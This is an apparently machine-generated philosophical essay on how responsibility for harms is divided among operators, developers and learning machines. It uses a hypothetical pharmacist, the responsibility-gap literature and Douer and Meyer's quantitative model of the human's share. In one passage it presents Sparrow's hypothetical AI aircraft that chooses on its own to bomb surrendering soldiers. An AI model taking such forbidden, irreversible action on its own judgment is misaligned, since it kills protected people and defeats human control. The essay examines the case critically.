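# How responsibility is divided between people and machines as the machines become more capable

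## What does it mean to be responsible for what a machine partner does?

People now share many tasks with automated systems. A driver supervises a car that steers itself, and a programmer hands a job to a software agent and looks at the result an hour later. A machine partner is a system that does part of a task and learned at least some of its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The operator is the person who works with the machine when it acts. The developer built the machine, and the deployer is the organisation that put it to work, such as a hospital or taxi company. When the joint work goes wrong, any of them might be responsible, and some people think the machine might be too.

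The question is hard partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers and crew because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. His doctors thought he was responsible for his actions because he was sane. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to learning machines and keeps four kinds of responsibility: role, causal, legal and moral. It assumes the people involved are sane.

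### One overdose, several verdicts

Suppose Ines is a hospital pharmacist. A system trained on the records of past patients recommends a dose of blood thinner for each patient on the ward, and Ines must approve each dose before it leaves the pharmacy. One evening the system recommends an ordinary dose for a man whose kidneys are failing and who needs far less. Ines approves it, and the man bleeds into the brain and survives with lasting damage.

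Even before anything went wrong, Ines had a responsibility to check each dose. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. Some positions come with bad duties, and Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable with the abilities and support the person has, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is requiring a person to take over an automated vehicle instantly. A hospital that expects Ines to review a whole medical record in ten seconds also gives her an unachievable duty.

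Ines's approval also helped cause the injury, which makes her causally responsible. On Porter and colleagues' test, a person need not be the main cause. The act need only be a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The kidney failure, the recommendation and the approval belong to such a set, and the rest would not have been sufficient without the approval. The developer's choice of training records probably passes the test too. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, seek a finer measure of how much the human contributes to outcomes on average over many cases. If Ines has no information except the system's and approves whatever it recommends, her share on such a measure is close to zero. Every dose still needs her click, so she is a cause of each outcome even though she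 makes almost no difference to how the outcomes turn out.

Being morally responsible means being a fitting target of praise or blame, and causing harm is not enough to make someone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person may well not be to blame. Porter and colleagues attribute an outcome to a person who caused it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. The person is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

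Legal liability, the obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty under the law, has its own rules. To win a negligence claim against Ines in a common-law country such as England or the United States, the patient must show that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that the injury falls within what the duty covers. If she was negligent, the hospital will usually be liable as her employer, which is called vicarious liability, so he may not need to pursue her at all. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be liable in this way without having contributed causally. This is consistent with Porter and colleagues, who list causation as a condition of liability, because Ines's act must have caused the injury even though the hospital's own acts need not have. If the system was defective, the developer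 may also be liable under strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

A person is answerable for an action if others can rightly ask for his or her reasons, which is a weaker condition than being to blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and AI, lists plain questions from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. The question about moral responsibility combines "accountable" and "answerable", but it is better to keep them separate. Ines is answerable for approving the dose whether or not she did anything wrong, and her reasons may clear her completely.

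Small changes to the story can alter one of these verdicts without altering the others. In every version below, her approval helped cause the injury, and the patient's family can fairly ask her why she gave it.

| What happened | Did she fail in her role? | Is she to blame? | Who might have to pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory had entered a wrong kidney result, and it looked normal | No, she checked | No | The laboratory or its owner |
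| The correct result was on her screen; she had time to look and did not | Yes | Yes | Ines, though more likely the hospital on her behalf |
| The correct result was three menus away, and the hospital allowed ten seconds a patient | On paper, yes | Little, if at all | The hospital, but a claim could still name Ines |

In the case of the ten-second check, Porter and colleagues warn that a clinician who carries out a wrong recommendation risks bearing all the liability for a fault in the system, in part because the person nearest the harm is often the easiest to sue.

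### Control and knowledge

Whether Ines is to blame depends mostly on two conditions, which philosophers usually treat as each necessary for blame and together sufficient. The control condition is that the person could have affected what happened. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what was at stake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to divide the knowledge condition into parts. John presses a button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John seems to need awareness of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may come of it, and what else he could do. If he took the button for a light switch, he lacks the first kind of awareness and, as a result, most of the others. Ines knows that she is approving a dose,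 but she may not know that it is an overdose. If her screen displays only a single number with a button beside it, she may also be unaware that a lower dose was an option.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. John is harder to excuse if he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about when a person is to blame for not knowing something. Some argue that ignorance is blameworthy only when it results from an earlier lapse that the person knew was wrong. People rarely think they are doing wrong when they skip a booklet, so on this view ignorance is rarely blameworthy. Opponents point to a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems to be at fault, although the allergy never crossed her mind. A pharmacist who has slowly stopped checking a system that is nearly always right looks more like the babysitter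 than like someone who knowingly cuts corners, so on the first view she would not be to blame.

An example Harry Frankfurt gave in 1969 challenges the natural reading of the control condition, which is that the person could have done otherwise. A man named Jones decides on an action by himself while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics doubt that the example rules out every alternative, but it is easy to construct a similar case at the pharmacy. Suppose the system would have released the dose even if Ines had refused it. Her careless approval would still reflect badly on her, although refusing would not have protected anyone.

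People are blamed for what they have done, but they can acquire a duty to prevent future harm without being to blame for anything. After the injury, the developer should find out why the system missed the kidney failure, and the hospital may have to switch it off for such patients, even if a laboratory error misled everyone the first time. A few philosophers, among them Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, tried to justify blame itself by its effects on future conduct, an approach that could appeal to a hospital that wants alert pharmacists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the main objection, that good effects might sometimes justify treating people as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent. Duties to prevent harm avoid this problem because a hospital can assign them without pretending that anyone did wrong.

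### Able, independent, permitted

People often confuse three properties when they call a machine "more advanced". Capability is how well the machine does the task. Autonomy is how much it decides without instruction. Authority is what its deployer permits it to do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a choice its designers make, separate from its ability. The paper describes a hypothetical agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping its model, tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver of occasional important steps, and finally an observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user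 before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, narrow job, as a thermostat does.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil, treats authority in a similar way. It compares machines with employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval first. The scheme rates each system on what it can do and, separately, on what it may do. A system's ability limits how much permission it can get. Within that limit, its permission depends on the risk and on whether someone can undo a mistake. For example, people can reverse an agent's changes to a code repository but not its commands to an industrial chemical process. A careless deployer can still ignore the limit and let an incapable system act without approval.

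A machine's capability is therefore a poor guide to its independence, yet most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead used records of actual use to measure how long the company's programming agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The very longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas growth from capability alone should have come in jumps. Anthropic concluded that users gave its models less latitude than the models could handle. The evidence comes from one company's product and mostly from programmers, who can usually undo a mistake.

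A separate vocabulary, which owes much to the debate over weapons, describes the human's role when the machine acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it could use force only on a human command, "human-on-the-loop" if a human operator could override it, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if it needed no human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) defines the three positions more generally as direct involvement in a process, oversight of an otherwise automated process, and absence from it. Ines is in the loop. She would be on the loop if the system sent doses to the ward by itself and she could stop them, and out of the loop if it dosed patients without involving her.

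People move between these positions even when the machine doesn't change. Anthropic found that newcomers to Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had moved from approving each step to watching, which doesn't necessarily mean they had stopped paying attention.

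Being in the loop does not guarantee influence either. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop, whatever its formal description. Douer and Meyer add the cases of a person who must decide solely on information from the machine and cannot evaluate it, and of an operator who has a duty to prevent a result but lacks the authority to do so. An official description of Ines as "in the loop" therefore establishes her role, but not how much control or knowledge she had.

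### What learning adds

Older automation could also hurt people, and its operators could also be inattentive. But with a conventional program, an investigator can in principle find the instruction that produced the bad result and the person who wrote it. Porter and colleagues write that machine learning lets a system reach its goals without explicit instructions for doing so. The engineers at the dosing company chose the records, the training method and the tests. The system's behaviour resulted from those choices, but no engineer decided that patients with failing kidneys should get the ordinary dose.

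For this reason, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) counts independence from explicit human instruction as a dimension of machine autonomy, alongside the more familiar independence from direct intervention and from continuous oversight. A system can be highly independent of instruction while depending heavily on intervention and oversight. For example, Ines approves every dose, but nobody wrote the rule that determines it.

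Some systems keep changing after they leave the developer. Porter imagines a care home with robots that help residents to stand up and that adjust their pressure and speed to each person's preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. The developers had worked with physical therapists to make the robot safe, and the home had deployed it with care. A dosing model that stays fixed after training is easier to deal with, because the hospital can test the same system that it will use, whereas an adaptive system may have changed since it was last tested. Both kinds of system make the knowledge condition for responsibility harder to meet, and adaptive ones also make the control condition harder to meet. This is why some philosophers fear a responsibility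 gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody can fairly be blamed.

### Why the shares need not add up

Responsibility for compensating a harm is roughly a fixed amount, so the more of it the developer takes on, the less the operator bears. When a patient is harmed, for example, whatever the developer pays towards the loss reduces what the hospital has to pay.

Finding a second party to blame doesn't by itself reduce the blame on the first. Suppose the developer knew that its training records contained almost no kidney patients and kept quiet, and that Ines had the correct result in front of her and did not look. The family can then blame the developer too, but Ines is no less to blame for failing to look, because her blame depends on what she did, what she could have known and what her duty was. The developer's conduct can reduce her blame only by changing one of those facts,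 for instance if false assurances about testing gave her good reason to trust the number.

Causal responsibility is harder to assign. If two people independently give a patient a fatal dose at the same moment, each dose would have been enough, and neither person did less because of the other. If it took both doses to kill, each person arguably contributed only part, though some philosophers deny that causing comes in degrees. Under the threshold test that Porter and colleagues use, any number of parties can count as causes. Douer and Meyer's measure is comparative, so it can show the human's contribution falling as the machine's grows. But even if Ines contributed less, it doesn't follow that the machine is to blame. Porter and colleagues hold that present AI systems can cause harm and have tasks but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. They argue that these systems cannot be morally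 responsible because they cannot choose not to act as they do, and cannot be legally responsible because no legal system recognises them as persons. It is also disputed whether a machine could ever become a moral agent, a being that can itself do right or wrong.

The question of whether responsibility shifts as machines improve combines three questions, and answering yes to one doesn't imply yes to the others. Does the human's causal share of the outcome fall? Does the human's blame fall? And does either pass to the machine, rather than to other people or to no one?

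## Why might nobody be responsible for what a learning machine does?

The phrase "responsibility gap" entered the debate about learning machines through a short paper from 2004. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the people who build and use such machines increasingly lack the control that blame requires. His argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
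2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they do not control it.
3. The makers and operators therefore do not deserve blame for what it does.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either.

Matthias leaves the fourth step mostly implicit. He attributes a learning machine's errors to the machine itself, but sets aside whether the machine is really intelligent, because he thinks the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although the case for a gap in liability is much weaker because strict liability does not depend on fault.

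People ordinarily blame whoever had control of a device. Matthias thinks that a manufacturer hands control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the device will do in normal use. Someone who burns down their own house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no user expects candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is to blame. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician is not at fault and society bears the cost. Matthias thinks that such accidents already happen and that learning machines will cause more and more of them.

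### How makers lose control

Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose the control they have over a conventional program as they adopt other ways of building machines.

Programmers lose the least control with an expert system, which stores facts and rules in readable form, such as rules for diagnosing a faulty motor. The programmer may not know the order in which the program searches for deductions, but anyone can still read the rules and correct a bad one, so Matthias does not consider this a big problem.

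A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, which training adjusts example by example, so there is no list of rules to read. Matthias wrote that engineers could discover what a network had learned only by running test cases, and could not look inside to see what it had failed to learn. If the dosing system in Ines's pharmacy is a neural network, its developer could have tested it on thousands of patients without noticing that it chose doses badly for those with failing kidneys.

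Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and in the systems Matthias had in mind it continues after delivery. He gives the example of lifts in an office tower where the 34th floor hosts a conference for a week. The lifts should learn to wait there when idle, and to stop doing so when the conference ends. They can learn this only by trying things, some of which will be mistakes. Even with a proof that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, an executive may wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer has to allow such errors for the lifts to improve.

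Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a route through a maze, a designer can start with many random strings of left and right turns, discard those that keep hitting walls, and recombine the more successful ones. The designer at least decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, evolution produces a program, and the designer may be unable to check its code for errors. Finally, autonomous agents, whether robots or software, act out of their makers' sight, so a maker may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

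Operators often cannot control these machines either. Matthias argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, such as a radar-based flight control system, or one that handles too many variables too fast, such as a controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. He also thinks society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

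A machine can have some of these problems without having them all. An unreadable network may behave very consistently, and a machine that learns on the job may be simple enough to inspect. The second step of the argument therefore holds better for some machines than for others.

### A weapon that chooses its own targets

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine attacked with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it.

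The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who deploy it take on that risk. More importantly, Sparrow argues, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

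Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons but would be unfair if a weapon really chose its own targets, because the officer would answer for decisions he or she did not control. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because punishment requires suffering, which he finds hard to imagine in a machine. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because respect for an enemy requires at least that someone can be responsible for the decision to kill.

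Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child assassin might kill a particular person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the commander still does not control what the child decides, and the child is too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will also act too independently for their commanders to be responsible, without enough moral understanding to be responsible themselves.

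Sparrow's argument differs from Matthias's, which rests on unpredictability. Sparrow thinks a commander can lack control even over an agent that nearly always does what the commander wants, because the agent could choose otherwise. He admits that what "could" means here must "remain somewhat mysterious". This is a serious weakness, because without an account of it, a commander with good evidence that a weapon almost always picks lawful targets looks much like one who fires accurate artillery.

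### Four kinds of gap

Both arguments are about blame, but other kinds of responsibility can also go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and nobody deserves blame. For example, an automated car has a driver, a manufacturer, several software suppliers and a regulator, and it crashes in a way that none of them could individually have predicted or prevented.
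- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes.
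- An active responsibility gap exists when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. The manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that protecting users' privacy is not her job.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created the culpability gap Matthias described. Large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that no individual is to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The other three gaps depend even less on unpredictability. For instance, a government could require its contractors to explain their software. The manager has a duty that she fails to see, so if her ignorance is her own fault, she may well be to blame for the resulting harm.

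### Foreseeing a risk without foreseeing the act

The main objection to Matthias is that people can deserve blame for an act they could not have predicted. A driver who speeds past a school does not know whether a child will step into the road, but does know what kind of harm speeding risks. The same goes for the owner of a dog known to bite.

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify and reduce the risks. Once it is out, she cannot control it or predict its behaviour with any precision, and it injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is clearly to blame, and that even believers in responsibility gaps should accept that there is no gap when someone was careless or malicious. He challenges them to identify a case that does leave a gap, where conduct that would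 be blameworthy if a conventional machine had caused the harm is blameless because the machine was autonomous. Cases where everyone took due care don't qualify, because an accident with a conventional machine would then be blameless too.

Matthias anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. He grants that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, but replies that this does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible. This standard is too strict, since makers of brakes and medicines cannot rule out errors either, and people still blame them for carelessness. One of his own examples also weakens his case. He describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, whose designers knowingly accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias says they are not to blame because they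 did the best they could, but that excuse depends on their good judgement rather than on any inability to foresee the errors.

A better reply is that people often do not know what due care requires. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of care for AI, as engineers do for bridges. The developers of the care-home robot that injured Tom could foresee that it might pull too hard on someone, but they could not easily foresee the combination of circumstances that made it do so. It is unclear how many such combinations a careful developer should test. Foreseeing a kind of harm gives people a reason to act differently only if the kind is specific enough to suggest what they should do.

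Uncertainty about standards doesn't always excuse people, because releasing a machine may itself be careless if nobody knows how to make it safe enough. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. They hold that some harms are blameless and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is machines whose level of risk is morally unacceptable.

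I think the objection defeats Matthias's general conclusion but leaves a narrower worry, that careful people working with learning machines may cause harms too unusual for any reasonable test to have caught.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) also denies that technology creates a gap, but it questions whether machines fall outside our practices of responsibility. Tigard thinks people can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its behaviour until it improves. Correction is useful, but an engineer can retrain the dosing system without thinking it did anything wrong, and the injured man's family would probably not see retraining as blaming anyone. Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace disagreements about responsibility gaps to an older dispute over whether being responsible is more basic than our practices of holding people responsible.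 Changing the practices could close a gap if they are more basic, but if being responsible is more basic, a new practice might only spread blame to people who don't deserve it.

### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless people remain blameworthy, so the incentive to take care remains. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even when they are not to blame. His reply is convincing about what people deserve, but incentives also depend on whether anyone can detect carelessness. If an opaque system contains parts from many suppliers, a careless supplier may escape blame because nobody can show where the fault lay.

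Königs is also unconvinced by Sparrow's claim that killing disrespects the enemy when no person is responsible for it. He thinks the symbolism matters much less than saving a life, and that a government could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, using them might be the most respectful choice. His point about saving lives is strong, but monuments are a poor substitute for what Sparrow says grieving relatives are owed, which includes knowing who was responsible and what their reasons were.

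John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and a doctor will fail one of them whatever she decides. People cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, by making them and living with the guilt, or by handing them to someone else. Handing a choice to another person moves the burden to that person, but Danaher argues that handing it to a machine can reduce the total burden, provided people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

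The doctor benefits from this arrangement, but the family of the patient who did not get the bed can still ask for reasons. Someone also chose the machine's goal or the records it learned from, so part of the tragic choice may have happened earlier. People who want someone to blame may not accept that there is nobody, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher's own earlier work, warn that a culpability gap may strengthen their desire for a scapegoat. Danaher's argument is most plausible when the options are about equally bad. It does not apply to the overdose that Ines approved, because that was a mistake and there was a better option.

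### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI leaves too many people responsible instead of too few. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged this off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would seem callous. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

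With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but does not remove it.

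Kiener recognises that the victims cannot in practice question everyone, and that singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unfair. Someone could resolve this by voluntarily taking responsibility, an idea that builds on his earlier *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*

One objection is that answerability is not blame. The victims of the crash could hear twenty honest people say they did their best, and still have nobody to blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they contributed to, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, except where the answers revealed a fault. This will not persuade people who think blame has value in itself. Answerability also does not guarantee a good answer. Kiener says a person can answer without giving a detailed explanation, so a doctor can be answerable for an AI-assisted diagnosis and still be unable to tell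 the patient why the system made it. His argument is compatible with a culpability gap and does not close the moral accountability gap.

### Which steps grow stronger as machines improve?

The first step, that blame requires control and knowledge, is about people, so it does not depend on how capable machines are. Greater capability does not strengthen the fourth step, that the machine does not deserve blame, and does not by itself refute it. Sparrow argues that a machine could know far more about tactics than any human and still not be the kind of thing that people can punish.

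The second step, that people cannot predict what the machine will do, becomes weaker as the machine improves, because its results are easier to predict. But it may also become stronger, because people may find it harder to predict how the machine will fail. Suppose a hospital gives 100,000 doses a year and its system gets one in 1,000 wrong. The hospital should expect about 100 errors a year, and if the errors are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120. Now suppose a better system gets only one in 100,000 wrong. Anyone can be almost certain that the next dose will be right, but the hospital should now expect one error a year, with about a 37% chance of none. From a hundred errors, the hospital might learn that the system makes mistakes with patients whose kidneys are failing. It would learn very little from one.

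Kiener writes that the best-performing systems, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to control and understand, though he does not measure this. Better machines are also harder to supervise for the reasons Matthias gave, since they are more likely to be faster or better informed than their operators. Sparrow expects that air combat will eventually leave too little time for a human to make a decision.

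The third step, that the makers and operators do not deserve blame, will probably hold for a larger share of the accidents that remain, because using a machine that rarely fails is easier to justify. But this differs from the gap Matthias described. Königs counts a case as a responsibility gap only if the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. If a hospital carefully tests a dosing system, finds that it makes far fewer errors than its pharmacists, and adopts it, a rare overdose may be nobody's fault in the same way as a rare side effect of a good medicine.

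## How much of the outcome is still the human's doing as the machine improves?

Ines approves every dose, but she may still make almost no difference to the outcomes. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model estimates how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the human alone. This number measures the human's share of causal responsibility, not blame, and a low share does not by itself excuse anyone.

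### Measuring the human share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the most that a choice between two options can have. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because heads is usually a safe guess, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. If the options in a choice X have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

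H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Now let X be the human's decision and Y the machine's recommendation. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the human's decision for someone who already knows the recommendation. When the human has the final word, Douer and Meyer define

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

The human's share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the decision, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation gives no clue to the decision. The general version of the model replaces the human's decision with the final outcome, and the recommendation with everything the machine does, including the information it gathers. It also covers machines that can override people, such as a car with automatic emergency braking.

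Suppose a machine recommends acting in half of all cases, and the human follows 80% of its recommendations to act and 80% of its recommendations not to act. The human then also acts in half of all cases, so H(X), the uncertainty about the human's action, is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. Dividing this by H(X) gives a human share of 0.72. If the human follows the machine 95% of the time, the share is 0.29, and at 99% it is 0.08.

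The human's share therefore differs from the fraction of cases in which the human overrules the machine. Someone who overrules it in 5% of cases has a share of 29%, because an observer who sees only the machine's recommendations cannot tell which ones will be overruled.

### Why the share falls

To predict the human's share before anyone uses a system, Douer and Meyer model how a sensible person would use it. Their model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions based on unclear evidence. Their example is a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, but the theory applies equally well to a pharmacy. There, each dose would have a danger score based on the evidence. Dangerous doses score higher on average than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. Detection sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations.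 A judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold midway between the averages is right 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 and the same midway threshold is right 87% of the time.

The threshold is the score above which whoever is judging a dose calls it dangerous. The best threshold depends on how common dangerous doses are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who works with a machine, as Ines does, should use two thresholds. She should need only weak evidence of her own to stop a dose the machine flags, but strong evidence to stop one it passes. The better the machine is, the further apart the two thresholds should be, until her own evidence rarely changes the decision.

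From this, Douer and Meyer derive that the human share falls as the machine's sensitivity rises, and rises with the human's own sensitivity. They also derive that the share approaches zero as the machine's sensitivity grows relative to the human's, provided that both weigh mistakes in the same way. In their numerical example, where 20% of objects are targets, the share is below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and very close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little even to a poor human judge.

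The share falls this fast because a weaker source of evidence adds little to a stronger one. If a human with sensitivity h and a machine with sensitivity m have independent evidence and pool all of it, their joint sensitivity is √(h² + m²). With a human as sensitive as the machine, joint sensitivity is 41% higher than the machine's alone. With a human half as sensitive, it is 12% higher, and with one a third as sensitive, 5%. These figures are upper limits for the model, because its machine reports only a verdict and not the strength of its evidence.

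The second proposition also states that the human's share tends to 1 as the ratio of machine to human sensitivity falls to zero. That is true if the machine becomes useless, but not if the human becomes perfect while the machine stays mediocre. If half of all doses are dangerous and the machine is right 69% of the time, its verdicts still partly predict a perfect human's, because both depend on which doses are dangerous, so the human's share would be about 0.89.

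The human's share of responsibility can stay high even when the machine is much better, if the machine is set up with different priorities from the human's. A developer who fears lawsuits might set the dosing system to flag anything doubtful, while Ines worries more about patients who miss a dose they need. Douer and Meyer compare how strong the evidence must be before the human and the machine classify something as a target. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share is below 10% if the two standards are similar, but rises to 40–50% if one is more than ten times as strict as the other. The human then has good reason to discount the machine's classifications, even though it is better at telling the cases apart.

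### When the loop makes no difference

In the weapon example, whether operators are in the loop or on the loop, they see the same verdict from the machine, have the same evidence of their own, and have the final word. An operator who makes the same decisions in both arrangements has the same share in the outcome. The arrangements differ only in what happens if the operator does nothing.

This result depends on the operator reaching a decision every time, because the model leaves out time pressure and inattention. If Ines leaves her desk, an unapproved dose stays in the pharmacy when she is in the loop but goes to the ward when she is on the loop. Still, Douer and Meyer have good grounds for concluding that requiring a human in the loop does not by itself ensure meaningful human control.

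### Do people behave as the model predicts?

The predictions assume a perfectly rational human who knows how good the machine is. Douer and Meyer (2019) tested these predictions in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, with students in Tel Aviv who played a factory's quality inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how the machine had classified the item. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

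In the first experiment, the researchers gave 30 students rectangles that were hard to tell apart (a sensitivity of 1) and another 30 students easier ones (2.3). Each student worked with a weak machine (a sensitivity of 1) and an accurate one (2.3). In the second experiment, 30 more students with a sensitivity of 1 used two accurate machines. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the good ones.

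| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between predicted and measured shares across the six conditions was 0.98. This is impressive, particularly because the model correctly predicted that students would rely much less on an accurate machine when its priorities differed from theirs. But shares that rise and fall together can still differ greatly in size. For example, weak students with an accurate machine that shared their priorities kept more than three times the share that the model recommended.

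The students relied too little on the machine because they overrated themselves. Their two thresholds should have been 3.9 standard deviations apart, but the gap averaged only 2.0 in both experiments. As a result, the students and the machine together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone. The students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. The human share may therefore fall more slowly in practice than in theory, and what remains of it may consist largely of mistakes. Most of the participants were engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, so it is uncertain whether the effect would be as large for pharmacists.

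### What the share leaves out

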